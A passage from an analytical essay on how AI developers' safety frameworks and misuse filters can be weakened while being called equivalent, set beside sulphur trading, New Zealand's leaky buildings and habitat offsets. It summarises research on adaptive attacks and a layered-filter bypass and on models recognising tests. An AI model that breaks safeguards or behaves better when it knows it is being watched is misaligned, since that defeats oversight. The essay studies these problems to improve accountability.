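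The developer should record the old filter's original 4%, with its uncertainty, and compare the new filter with that figure using the best attacks now available. Testing both filters on the attacks people used two years ago could reproduce the 4%, but real attackers now use different methods. The developer should still run the two filters side by side on current attacks. If the new filter matches the old one but does worse than the original figure, the replacement did not cause the loss. The developer would still have to repair that loss under a rule that compares protection today with protection at the time of the promise.

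*A victim of its own progress*, which discusses trials of migraine drugs, similarly recommends countering creep by basing margins at least partly on the comparison drug's original placebo trials, and not only on its results in a later head-to-head trial. This works as long as the older trials are still relevant. The FDA warns that a non-inferiority trial may not be justified at all if a disease or its treatment has changed too much. Attackers' methods can change that much between one AI model and the next.

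### Attackers are not patients

So far the calculations have treated attacks like patients in a trial, each with some fixed chance of getting past the filter. But attackers study filters to find their weaknesses. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models against attacks designed for each one. In the originally reported results, almost no attacks succeeded against most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original figures may have been accurate for the attacks originally tried, but they did not apply to someone who knew the defence and had time to work on it.

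A filter's leak rate depends on who is attacking it and how much effort they make. Two filters can both let through 4% of prepared attacks, yet a skilled attacker might break one in an hour and need a month to break the other.

The sample-size formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which they rarely are, because testers repeat methods that work and learn from those that fail. Suppose 20 testers make 101 attempts each, which gives the required total of 2,020. If the correlation between results from the same tester is 0.1, the standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 100 × 0.1, or 11. The 2,020 attempts then provide about as much information as 184 independent ones, enough for the developer to reliably rule out a loss of about 6.6 points, but not one of 2 points.

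Cunningham and colleagues' testers found one serious vulnerability in Anthropic's newer filters. Nobody can infer from that how often future attacks will succeed, because once someone finds a method that works, others can copy it.

Developers hope that several layers of safeguards will make up for weaknesses in each. If two filters each let through 4% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 0.16% get past both. If the same attacks defeat both filters, 4% still get through. McKenzie, Hollinsworth, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, built a system in which one filter checked the request and another checked the answer. Existing attacks never succeeded against it on a set of requests related to catastrophic misuse. The researchers then found a way to defeat each layer in turn and combined these into an attack that succeeded 71% of the time. A developer that replaces one layer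 therefore has to test all the layers together again, because the new one may share a weakness with those that remain.

Safeguards that depend on the model's own behaviour, such as its willingness to refuse dangerous requests, are also hard to compare because models can often recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human judges. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model will behave differently in one. But if a newer model recognises tests more often and behaves better in them than in real use, its scores can improve while its conduct in real use stays the same or gets worse. Giving the old and new models the same test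 does not remove this error, because the error affects them differently.

None of these tests measures the risk of a catastrophe, the outcome people most want to prevent. By the rule of three, a company would need about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to show from experience alone that the yearly chance was below 1 in 10,000. It can count successful attacks in a laboratory, but it needs a further argument to infer the risk of a catastrophe from that count.

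### What a safety case can establish

Developers can set out that argument, with evidence for each step, in a safety case. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) gives one for a hypothetical AI assistant. The developer first pays experts to attack the safeguards and estimates how much effort it takes to get past them. It then uses that estimate in a mathematical model to predict how many would-be attackers the extra effort would deter and how much harm the rest could do. It repeats the estimate after release so that it can respond when the safeguards become easier to get past.

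Suppose 3,000 people try to misuse the model. If 4% would persist for the ten hours it takes to defeat the old filter, 120 would succeed. If only 1% would persist for the 30 hours it takes to defeat the new one, 30 would succeed. The hours come from tests, but the shares who persist are largely guesswork, because nobody can run an experiment on people who want to build weapons. If 3% would persist for 30 hours, 90 would succeed.

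A safety case with inputs this uncertain cannot prove that the new filter is within 2 points of the old one, but it may be able to show which filter is better. Fewer people will persist for 30 hours than for 10. If the new filter takes at least as long to defeat for every kind of attacker and every kind of dangerous request, it should let no more people succeed, provided that the number who try stays the same. The developer does not need to know what that number is or how patient those people are. But if the new filter takes longer to defeat with one method and less time with another, the developer again has to guess how many attackers would use each method.

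A fair comparison requires the developer to use the same model of attackers in both safety cases and to measure again, at the time of the change, how much effort it takes to get past each filter. These measurements can go out of date quickly. Anthropic's automated attacker got around its filters much faster than the outside participants had, so a safety case based on the time people needed would greatly overestimate the protection against anyone with a similar tool.

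A safety case can also cover changes that a test of filters misses. If the company plans to release a more capable model along with the new filter, it can include the expected growth in attacks in its safety case and check whether the improvement is large enough. In the invented example, successes would stay below the original 120 until the number of people trying had quadrupled to 12,000. An outside reviewer could dispute the growth forecast or ask how many of those people would have tools like Anthropic's automated attacker.

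## How can a claim of equivalence hide a weakening?

Before an outside reviewer reads a safety case, the company has chosen which risks to include, which baseline to use and how to measure the result. Those choices can make weaker protection look equivalent even if every published figure is accurate. The table gives six invented examples for the developer whose original filter let through 4% of serious attempts. The statements in the middle column are all true, and the people making them may believe that protection has not fallen.

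| Route | What the company can truthfully say | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower outcome | The new filter blocks as many biological requests as the old one | It no longer covers chemical weapons |
| Moved baseline | Our filter is still better than our rival's | It now lets through 10% |
| Favourable metric | The new filter blocks 99% of the attacks in our test | The test contains few skilled attacks |
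| Netting | Fewer dangerous requests succeed overall | More chemical requests succeed |
| Promised safeguard | With the planned monitoring, protection is as good as before | The monitoring is not running yet |
| Weaker evidence | We still estimate that 4% get through | The estimate rests on 50 trials instead of 2,000 |

### A narrower outcome

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard was meant to protect model weights against most would-be thieves. In a footnote to version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from 31 March 2025, Anthropic promised to control "most insider risk". It excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees whom a government has recruited or coerced. In the new footnote in version 2.2, in force from 14 May, Anthropic promised to control only "basic insider risk" and excluded all "sophisticated or state-compromised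 insiders".

Anthropic defines these terms mainly by access rather than skill. A sophisticated insider has, or can request, access to the systems that process model weights, while a basic insider has no such access, even temporarily. Anthropic therefore excluded the employees best placed to steal the weights, however unskilled they might be. It left "internal employees" on the main list of attackers that the standard covered, so a reader who skipped the footnote would have seen no difference. In its version history, Anthropic called the change a "minor revision".

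Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 standard. The obvious criticism is that the company relaxed a requirement just before it had to meet it. Karnofsky's account partly supports this. He recalls that staff disagreed about whether the standard covered skilled employees with authorised access, and the new wording adopted the reading that was easier to meet.

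Anthropic gave its reasons in its changelog. For weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to this. Few employees could steal the weights, so Anthropic judged that they did not significantly affect the risk. For AI that automates research, it worried mainly about a model sabotaging the company from inside, which requires no theft.

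This argument may be right, but even if few people could steal the model, many could end up with it, because one employee could publish the weights for anyone to download. Anthropic also argued that the protection was unnecessary, not that something else now provided it. A rule against narrowing the range of threats covered would have forbidden the change. Under a rule about residual risk, whether the change was allowed would depend on how likely such a theft was, and Anthropic gave no estimate.

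Anthropic at least published a marked-up copy of the new version. Meta was less open in March 2025, when it replaced the published file of its framework without changing the version number. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared the two files and found that Meta had narrowed the scope of the whole framework from models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones to only those that exceed them. If Meta later said that it had applied its framework to every model in scope, that statement would cover fewer models than before.

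### A moved baseline

A company can also stop comparing its protection with its own past and start comparing it with a rival's. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may lower the safeguards it requires if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must meet three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
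- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Suppose 3,000 people try to misuse the developer's model, and everyone it blocks then tries a rival's equally capable model once. If the rival has no filter, all 3,000 eventually succeed however good the developer's filter is, so loosening the developer's filter would do no additional harm.

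If the rival's filter lets through half of all attempts, the developer's filter still matters. When the developer's filter lets through 4%, 120 people succeed straight away and 1,440 of the rest succeed with the rival's model, for a total of 1,560. Loosening the filter to let through 40% raises the total to 2,100. The developer is still more protective than its rival, so it meets the third condition, but another 540 people get dangerous help. The first condition ought to prevent this, but that depends on OpenAI's judgement of what counts as a meaningful increase and on a guess about how many people would turn to the rival.

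The third condition also stops two companies with the same clause from undercutting each other in turn, since neither may offer less protection than the other. A careless third company could still lead both to weaken their protections. OpenAI's internal advisers also consider other developers' models when they judge whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI does not apply the three conditions to that judgement.

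OpenAI isn't the only company with such a provision. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent ones, because it would then add little to the risk. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government for regulation, but not to stay more protective than the other developer. According to Zhu, Google DeepMind added a provision in September 2025 that lets it consider risk relative to competitors when deciding on deployment. Stelling and colleagues warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that such comparisons could let companies collectively weaken their standards over time.

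A baseline can also creep because nobody has fixed its date. In February 2025, Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research was progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In September the company changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", removing the 2x example and the dates that defined the baseline.

Suppose progress speeds up to 1.6 times its 2020–2024 rate, stays there for two years, and then reaches twice the original rate. Under the old wording, the rate has doubled. Someone who includes those two years in "historical rates" could call this an increase of only 25% and say the threshold is still some way off.

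Google DeepMind had previously counted both models that could speed up research in this way and models that had already done so, but now it counted only the latter. In its announcement, the company said it had "sharpened" its definitions. The removed "2x" was only an example, so the company had some discretion before the change too, but a critic could at least have held it to that example.

### A favourable metric

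When a company chooses which results to publish, even a sound test can mislead. Take a new filter that is worse than the old one by exactly the margin. It has about a 2.5% chance of passing a single non-inferiority test. If the developer runs ten separate tests and publishes only the best, the chance that at least one is a pass is

1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 22%

The developer could get a similar effect by measuring the filter in ten ways, although the effect is smaller if the measures tend to agree. To prevent this, the developer has to name the test and the measure in advance and publish every result.

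A numerical threshold can also be too easy to meet. Zhu quotes a criterion that xAI, which makes the Grok models, used until June 2026. To be deployed, a model had to have a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK. If an old model had scored 10% and a new one 45%, xAI could have said truthfully that both met its standard.

In June xAI replaced this figure with a general requirement that each risk be acceptable, without publishing an explanation. The new requirement may lead to better decisions than the old test did. But outsiders cannot check whether xAI finds a risk acceptable, whereas they could have checked a score on MASK.

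### Gains that pay for losses

Netting a loss against a gain is hardest to judge when the company can state the loss exactly but can only assert the gain. Anthropic, for example, extended the interval between its tests for dangerous abilities from three months to six, and said the shorter interval had led staff to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones.

Better tests could make up for fewer of them, but only if they are much better. Suppose a dangerous ability appears at a random moment, tests take place every T months, and each round has a probability q of detecting it. The wait until the next round is half an interval on average, and each round that misses the ability adds a whole interval. The average delay before anyone detects it is

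T × (1/q − ½)

If rushed tests every three months detect the ability 60% of the time, the average delay before detection is 3.5 months. Tests every six months have to detect it about 92% of the time to match that delay. If the rushed tests detect it more than two thirds of the time, even perfect tests every six months take longer on average to detect it.

This calculation is somewhat unfair to Anthropic. It assumes each round of testing has an independent chance of finding an ability, but a rushed team that always leaves out the same technique may miss the same ability every time. Anthropic admitted some of its tests had left out basic techniques. It also kept a second trigger, which required a full assessment before six months had passed if a model's performance jumped enough. Anthropic's argument is therefore plausible, but the company gave no figures for how much the extra time improved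 the tests.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this schedule with Risk Reports every three to six months. Zhu found that the company announced the new timing but never said it had dropped the performance trigger. Someone who compared only the intervals would conclude that testing had become at least as frequent.

### Safeguards that are not there yet

A company that removes a safeguard in January and plans to install its successor in June has less protection for five months. It can hide the gap by counting the successor in its estimate of protection from January. Under OpenAI's framework, staff compile a report on "planned safeguards", which the advisory group then uses to judge the effectiveness of the "safeguards in place". This wording does not clearly rule out counting a plan as a working safeguard, though there is no documented case of OpenAI doing so.

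In October 2024, Anthropic changed its rule for what to do if its models advanced faster than its ability to follow the required safety procedures. Under the first version of its policy, it had to pause training or delay deployment. In the second version, it promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until the required safeguards were ready. Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's own account of the revision.

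By version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy could approve interim measures that gave "the same level of assurance" but were faster or simpler to put in place. The people making this claim of equivalence are also in charge of the release. The claim can still be true. For example, blocking every answer about dangerous biology is much simpler than building an accurate filter and could be just as safe, though it would annoy many legitimate users. The policy also required Anthropic to withdraw a model if it could find no adequate interim measure, but it set no deadline for replacing interim measures with the full safeguards.

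Zhu quotes stricter wording from Meta's 2026 framework. At the relevant risk level, Meta may deploy a model only if sufficient mitigations are "defined, implemented and validated", so a safeguard that is only planned does not qualify.

### The same estimate on weaker evidence

A company can keep reporting the same level of protection while becoming less sure of the figure. If 81 of 2,020 attacks get past a filter, the estimated leak rate is 4%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 5%. If two of 50 get past, the estimate is still 4%, but the interval runs from about 1% to 14%. A company that publishes only the estimate conceals that the true rate could now be three times the estimate.

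Anthropic acknowledged a similar problem in February 2026, when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic still placed the model below the threshold, but on weaker evidence. It compensated in part by publishing a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work.

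Companies have also weakened promises to collect evidence. Zhu reports that OpenAI once committed to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. In April 2025 it replaced this commitment with a clause on outside evaluation that leaves much more to its own discretion, and it did not mention the difference in any of the twelve items in its changelog. Google DeepMind had written that it would use red-teaming to update its safety cases, and later wrote that it may update them if it considers this necessary. Each change makes it easier for a company to keep believing an estimate that is no longer true, although neither makes a model more dangerous by itself.

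### How often developers loosen their commitments

To find out how common such changes are, Zhu collected the public versions of all twelve developers' frameworks. Seven developers had published more than one version, and Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a result. Zhu then checked whether someone reading only the company's own account of the revision would learn of each change and its direction.

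Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Where companies published an account of their changes, they did not clearly identify 70% of these weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions that came with an account.

Many accounts covered what a change was about but not whether it strengthened or weakened the commitment. Microsoft, for instance, had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, then changed this to at least every twelve months. In its changelog, it described this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A reader would learn that the timing had changed, but not that the discussions could now be half as frequent.

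Longer explanations did not reliably help. Anthropic's account of its February 2026 rewrite was more than 14,000 words long but did not clearly identify 58 of 86 material changes. One of those 58 ended a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. In version 2.2, the list had one entry, the ability to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks.

Zhu's headline figure makes the trend look more one-sided than it was. It leaves out 173 commitments that developers added. With those included, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. The figure also counts 54 changes as weakenings even though they tightened a commitment in one respect and loosened it in another. Without them, it falls from 75% to 70%. A company is most likely to claim that the gains make up for the losses when a change is mixed in this way.

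The gap between 70% and 52% depends on treating a vague mention like Microsoft's as a failure to identify the change. If vague mentions count, the accounts left out 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So companies mentioned both kinds of change about equally often, but described strengthenings more clearly.

Language models helped to code the changes and did all the reliability checks. Zhu, who had written the coding rules, settled the disputes, and no other person coded the changes independently. All the models were versions of Claude, whose developer is one of the companies in the study. On a sample of 50 commitments, two other Claude models largely agreed with Zhu about which changes were weakenings, but agreed less about whether the company had disclosed them.

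A more basic limit is that Zhu measured texts rather than protection, so the method does not distinguish good replacements from bad ones. A company that stopped forcing its users to change their passwords would appear to have removed a commitment, although its users would probably be safer. Such a study would also show no change if a company's filter went from letting through 4% of attacks to letting through 20%, as long as the company left its framework alone.

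Stelling and colleagues met the same difficulty when they scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. They found that some commitments had become weaker without clear justification. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* concludes that without changelogs and reasons, outsiders cannot easily distinguish legitimate adaptation from weakening. Every developer scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". A company can change what it means by "acceptable" without editing its framework, so a complete record of revisions would not show the change.

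### Pressure on the people who measure

Under an outcome-level rule, a measurement can determine whether a company may retire an expensive safeguard. In frameworks with capability thresholds, a measurement also determines whether a company needs new safeguards before it can proceed. The more the company has to lose, the more pressure its staff are under to reach a favorable result.

Karnofsky describes this pressure from inside Anthropic. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years its models would need the protection against state-backed hackers that the old policy implied. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have it ready in time unless the company paused development, possibly for years, or restricted its models so severely that the effect would be similar. The company could avoid all of this if it found that its models lacked the dangerous capabilities,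 and he felt that its risk assessment was under pressure that could distort it.

Such pressure can matter without anyone falsifying a result. Staff can accept a reassuring result at once but ask for another test when the result is alarming. They can also find good reasons why a worrying score exaggerates what the model could do in practice.

Anthropic's old policy had a defence against this. If the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. In May 2025 Anthropic put its ASL-3 protections in place because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. So the pressure evidently does not always distort the result. But Anthropic was able to put the ASL-3 protections in place, whereas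 it had no realistic way to meet the next standard in time. A rule probably distorts measurement most when the company could not meet the requirements that failing the test would trigger.

A measure-level rule gives staff no reason to exaggerate how well a replacement works, because the old safeguard has to stay anyway. Some pressure remains, though, because someone still has to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need the listed safeguards.

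### Corrections and weakenings

Many loosened commitments may simply correct mistakes. Companies wrote their first frameworks with little experience, and if they leaned towards caution, most later corrections would loosen something. Some of these corrections are harmless. For example, OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels from its framework in 2025 because they had played no part in how it was applied.

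Other cases are harder to classify. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. It said it had needed some threshold while it learned more about the threat, and now thought the levels of ability it had first considered did not require ASL-3 protection. That could be an honest correction or a convenient conclusion for a company whose models were improving quickly, and the text would be the same in either case.

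The timing of a change is some evidence of whether it hides a weakening, because a company gains much more by relaxing a threshold that its next model will cross than one that its models are years from reaching. Anthropic made the insider exclusion eight days before a release that depended on the standard, which looks bad by this test, although a convenient change can still be right.

The direction of a company's other corrections is also informative, because a company looking honestly for mistakes should find some rules that were too lax. Zhu counted ten strengthened commitments and six weakened ones in Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision. In OpenAI's April 2025 revision, two became stronger and 30 weaker, although OpenAI also added ten new ones. OpenAI's first framework may have been much too strict, but the company would need more evidence to show that than Google DeepMind would need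 to defend its six weakened commitments.

Testing the reason the company gave would provide better evidence. Anthropic could run its old, quick tests and its new, thorough ones on the same models, and count the dangerous abilities that only the thorough tests found. If there were many such abilities, the longer interval would look like an improvement. For the insider exclusion, testers with the same access as ordinary staff could try to steal dummy weights, first under the controls Anthropic had before May 2025 and then under the current ones. If they succeeded no more often under the current controls, Anthropic would have narrowed its promise without reducing its protection against insiders. Outsiders cannot run either experiment unless Anthropic gives them access to its systems.

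## What happened where regulators fixed results instead of measures?

Outsiders have been better able to observe several environmental and building rules that fix a result and leave the method open. A limit on sulphur dioxide from American power plants met its target at a lower cost than forecasters had expected. In New Zealand, builders working under a code of this kind put up thousands of houses that later rotted. Policies that let developers replace the habitats they destroy have succeeded about a third of the time. In 2025 the British government took a similar approach to protected sites and species in England, although the official watchdog had called its bill a regression.

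### Sulphur dioxide from American power plants

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which turns into acid rain and into fine particles that harm people's health. In the 1970s the US government limited its concentration in local air. According to *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012), utilities complied by building more than 400 tall stacks, many over 500 feet high. The local air became cleaner, but the pollution came down as acid rain tens or hundreds of miles away.

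Congress also moved towards prescribing equipment. Its 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act in effect required new coal plants to install scrubbers, devices that remove sulphur dioxide from exhaust gas, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. In *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued that this policy served the eastern producers of high-sulphur coal, who stood to lose customers to cleaner western coal. The requirement also made new plants more expensive, which gave utilities a reason to keep older, dirtier ones running.

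In 1990 Congress fixed a result again, this time for the whole country. From 2000, about 3,200 generating units could together emit no more than 8.95 million tons of sulfur dioxide a year, roughly half the 1980 level. The government gave each plant allowances to emit one ton each. Plants could install scrubbers, change their coal or run less, and could sell or save any allowances they did not need.

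Owners had little room to dispute a penalty, because instruments measured each plant's emissions continuously and the fine was $2,000 for every ton beyond the plant's allowances. Buying an allowance was cheaper than paying the fine even when the price peaked at just over $1,200 in 2005, and compliance was nearly 100%.

By 2004 power plants emitted 10.2 million tons a year, 36% less than the 15.9 million of 1990, although they generated 25% more electricity from coal. If emissions had grown in line with coal power, they would have reached almost 20 million tons. The cap therefore worked like an outcome-level rule about residual risk. Plants had to become cleaner as they generated more power, just as the developer in the filter example has to improve its filter as attempts increase. Annual emissions fell to the 8.95 million target in 2007.

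Schmalensee and Stavins report estimates that the scheme cost between 15% and 90% less than various rules prescribing the method would have. The main dispute is how much of the credit belongs to railway deregulation. After Congress deregulated freight rates in 1976 and 1980, the cost of shipping low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest fell by more than half. Some utilities would have switched to this coal without the scheme, and emissions at the plants it covered were falling before it began. About a third of the reductions in the early years came from deregulation and two thirds from the scheme.

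Cheap coal would also have lowered the cost of some prescriptive rules, so the estimates may overstate the cap's advantage. But a rule that required scrubbers everywhere might have prevented utilities from using the coal to comply. Of the 263 units in the scheme's first phase, 52% mainly switched or blended coal, and only about 10% installed scrubbers. The cap let utilities benefit from the railways' help even though Congress had not planned for it.

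The instruments measured tons of gas, but Congress had mainly wanted to protect lakes and forests, which recovered much more slowly than expected. The scheme still produced benefits of $59 billion to $116 billion a year, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion, but more than 95% of the benefits came from improvements in human health that nobody had anticipated. Congress had misjudged what harm the gas did, and it was lucky that the error worked in the public's favour.

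As evidence about the fine particles grew, the cap began to look too lenient, but the law gave the Environmental Protection Agency no power to tighten it. A bill to tighten it failed in 2005, and in 2008 a court overturned the agency's attempt to do so by regulation. Later rules restricted trading between states, and the market for allowances collapsed. A fixed level of protection can become outdated, just as a fixed device can, if nobody has the authority to raise it.

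### New Zealand's leaky buildings

On 1 January 1993, New Zealand replaced its detailed building standards with a code that stated how buildings had to perform. Layton writes in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the purpose was to help the economy by making construction more innovative and efficient. Builders could follow a published method or propose an alternative solution that met the same requirement, such as keeping water out. Local councils, or private certifiers who competed with them for the work, decided whether the alternative was good enough.

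They had to decide long before anyone could measure the result. Many of the houses that failed had smooth, plaster-like cladding over a timber frame. Rain got in through small gaps, could not drain away, and rotted the timber out of sight. Because the damage took years to show, builders kept building houses the same way.

*Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) reports that the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated the financial liability at NZ$11.3 billion. This was the lowest of several estimates in 2010 and equalled about 6% of the country's annual output. The highest, $33 billion, assumed that 110,000 homes would each cost an average of $300,000 to repair or replace.

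Zuccollo and Hensen note that earlier reviewers blamed the performance-based law itself. In 2004 the government replaced the system with one that was more conservative but still performance-based, according to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, a thesis that used court cases and official rulings to identify what had gone wrong. That choice suggests a narrower diagnosis, because the government would have had good reason to go back to prescribing methods if stating results had been the whole problem.

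*Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* puts much of the blame on a confusion between risk and uncertainty. People facing a risk can estimate the odds, but nobody knew the odds that a new kind of wall would leak. Insurance and lawsuits were therefore poor at identifying the main causes of the leaks and pricing them. Local authorities ran the system separately, with only weak feedback to correct it.

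In *Regulatory regimes and accountability*, the political scientist Peter May (2007) examines who is accountable for failures when rules regulate results or management systems instead of prescribing actions. His cases cover buildings, fire safety, food and nuclear plants. He finds gaps in accountability at several levels, and argues that these can undermine regulation and allow subtle forms of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees.

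Such a gap in accountability could open in building. If a code requires a strip of metal above every window, an inspector who passes a window without one has clearly made a mistake. If the code requires only that the wall keep water out, the inspector can rely on the designer, and the designer on the manufacturer of the cladding. If the wall rots ten years later, each of them can blame the others.

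A prescriptive code would probably have prevented some of the damage by limiting builders to kinds of wall with a long track record in New Zealand's climate, but it would also have excluded any better new ones.

### Replacement habitats

"No net loss" policies come closer than a building code to an outcome-level non-regression rule, because their baseline is the nature that already exists. Someone who wants to build on a wetland must first avoid or reduce the damage where possible, then offset the rest by creating, restoring or protecting habitat elsewhere.

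The US National Research Council reviewed American wetland compensation in 2001. Permits required about 1.8 acres of compensation for every acre that developers filled in, but the council concluded that the programme was not achieving its goal for wetland functions, such as storing floodwater and supporting wildlife. Some of the promised wetlands never appeared, and others worked poorly.

Zu Ermgassen, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *The ecological outcomes of biodiversity offsets under "no net loss" policies*, searched the worldwide evidence and found 15,715 articles. Only 32 studies, from five countries, met their criteria for reporting what had happened to nature under such policies. From these studies, they assessed 48 policies or individual offsets. Seventeen had achieved no net loss and 15 had not. In eight, the result depended on what the researchers measured, and the remaining eight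 could not be judged.

Even the count of 17 successes may be too high. Seven of the 12 regional programmes that the reviewers could judge had succeeded, but the studies of all seven measured only habitat area. A shallow pond and a mature marsh of the same size count equally on that measure. Where researchers compared the quality of individual sites, the replacements tended to be worse than the habitats they replaced.

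A programme can also offset the losses it covers while the region as a whole loses habitat. In Florida, companies restored 58,575 hectares of wetland between 2001 and 2011 to sell credits to developers. Over the same period the state lost a net 5,600 hectares a year, possibly because federal law does not cover every wetland. An official who checked only the registered projects would have missed much of that loss.

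Requiring more than one hectare of replacement habitat for each hectare lost seems to help. Among projects that created or restored habitat, seven of the 11 whose replacement was larger than the area lost succeeded on every measure, compared with two of the 12 whose replacement was the same size or smaller. But part of this advantage comes from the scoring method, because Zu Ermgassen and colleagues multiplied results per hectare by the relative size of the replacement. A new habitat twice as large with 60% as many fish per hectare therefore scores 120% of the original.

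In New South Wales, developers cleared 21,928 hectares of native vegetation under one law, and the offsets protected 83,459 hectares elsewhere that already had trees. The programme did not achieve no net loss, even though it protected almost four hectares for each one cleared. Protecting a forest compensates for a loss only if someone would otherwise have cut it down. At that ratio, the policy would break even only if more than a quarter of the protected land would otherwise have been cleared. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues found that policies commonly overestimated the background rate of decline, and none of the six studies of this kind of offset found that it had worked.

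None of the four studies of forests reported success either, although about two thirds of the world's offsets are in forests. The record has since improved a little. Devenish and colleagues found in 2022 that a large mine in Madagascar was on track to prevent as much deforestation elsewhere as it had caused. But they studied a single mine and measured forest cover, which does not show whether the animals that lived at the mine site have habitat in the forests it saved.

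Regulators often failed to enforce the permits. In the ten studies of compliance, developers met between 4% and 75% of requirements, though the studies defined compliance differently. Few of these policies let regulators fine a developer whose replacement habitat failed, whereas the owner of a coal plant knew the penalty for each excess ton emitted. Even full compliance would not have guaranteed success, because some permits set conditions that had little to do with how well the new habitat worked.

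### England's delivery plans

The *Environmental governance* part of the UK's Environment Act 2021 requires a minister to state either that, in the minister's view, a new bill will not reduce the existing level of environmental protection, or that the minister cannot say so but the government wishes to proceed anyway. The minister may take into account that different provisions might protect the environment equally well or better. The test is whether the overall level of protection falls, and the government that proposes the change also makes that judgment.

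Ministers gave the more reassuring statement for the Planning and Infrastructure Bill, which they introduced in March 2025. Under the existing law, an authority could normally approve a project only if it had established that the project would not harm the integrity of the most strictly protected sites. Courts had interpreted this as leaving no room for reasonable scientific doubt. The bill let developers instead pay a levy towards an Environmental Delivery Plan, under which Natural England, the government's nature agency, would carry out conservation work. A minister could approve a plan if this work was "likely to be sufficient to outweigh" the damage to each protected feature that the plan identified.

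The Office for Environmental Protection, a public watchdog, disagreed with the ministers' statement. In the Office for Environmental Protection's *Planning and Infrastructure Bill* (2025), a letter of 2 May, it called the provisions "a regression". Several of its objections concern the same methods that can hide a weakening in an AI framework:

- The minister would assume that all the planned conservation work would happen, even if there was evidence that it might not.
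- The plan would record the state of nature at its start, perhaps ten years before anyone applied to build, so the baseline could miss improvements in between.
- The work could benefit the same feature at another site, so in an extreme case a developer could destroy a protected site entirely.

The two sides also meant different things by protection. The watchdog was defending the certainty that the old law required before anyone could risk harm, while ministers were defending the result they expected on average. Suppose a plan has an 80% chance of increasing a rare species by 10% and a 20% chance of reducing it by 20%. On average the species gains 4%, so a minister could say that the plan improves the outcome. The old law would not have allowed it, because a 20% chance of harm leaves plenty of reasonable doubt.

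The government amended the bill in July 2025, and it became law that December. These are the main changes to the plans:

| | Bill as introduced | Act |
|---|---|---|
| Test for approval | Conservation work is "likely to be sufficient to outweigh" the damage | The work "will materially outweigh" the damage by the plan's end date, within ten years |
| Work at another site | Allowed | Allowed only if Natural England considers that it would help the feature more |
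| Back-up measures | Optional | Compulsory |
| Timing of the work | Not specified | Plan must set out the expected order of conservation work and building |

The Office for Environmental Protection wrote on 17 July that these amendments "substantially allay our concerns", but that the bill would still, in some respects, weaken the protection written into law. In FTB Chambers' *Building a Better Bill* (2025), the barrister Emma Rowland argues that weighing damage against benefits involves more judgement than the old test did. The Act also no longer requires an overriding public interest before a developer can rely on compensation elsewhere. But Rowland accepts that planning conservation over a larger area may achieve more than protecting nature one project at a time.

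Ministers never conceded the point. In a written answer of 18 November, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Planning* (2025), Baroness Taylor of Stevenage said the bill would not reduce "overall levels" of environmental protection. The word "overall" does not appear in the statement that the 2021 Act requires. Adding it makes the claim easier to defend, because it suggests gains in one place can offset losses in another.

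Nobody knows yet whether nature will gain. Natural England's *Notification of intention to prepare Environmental Delivery Plans* lists 23 plans, 16 for nutrient pollution and seven for great crested newts, but ministers had no power to approve any before 18 February 2026. Natural England, which writes the plans and carries out the conservation work, says it will also report halfway through each plan and at the end on whether that work is outweighing the damage (Natural England, 2025).

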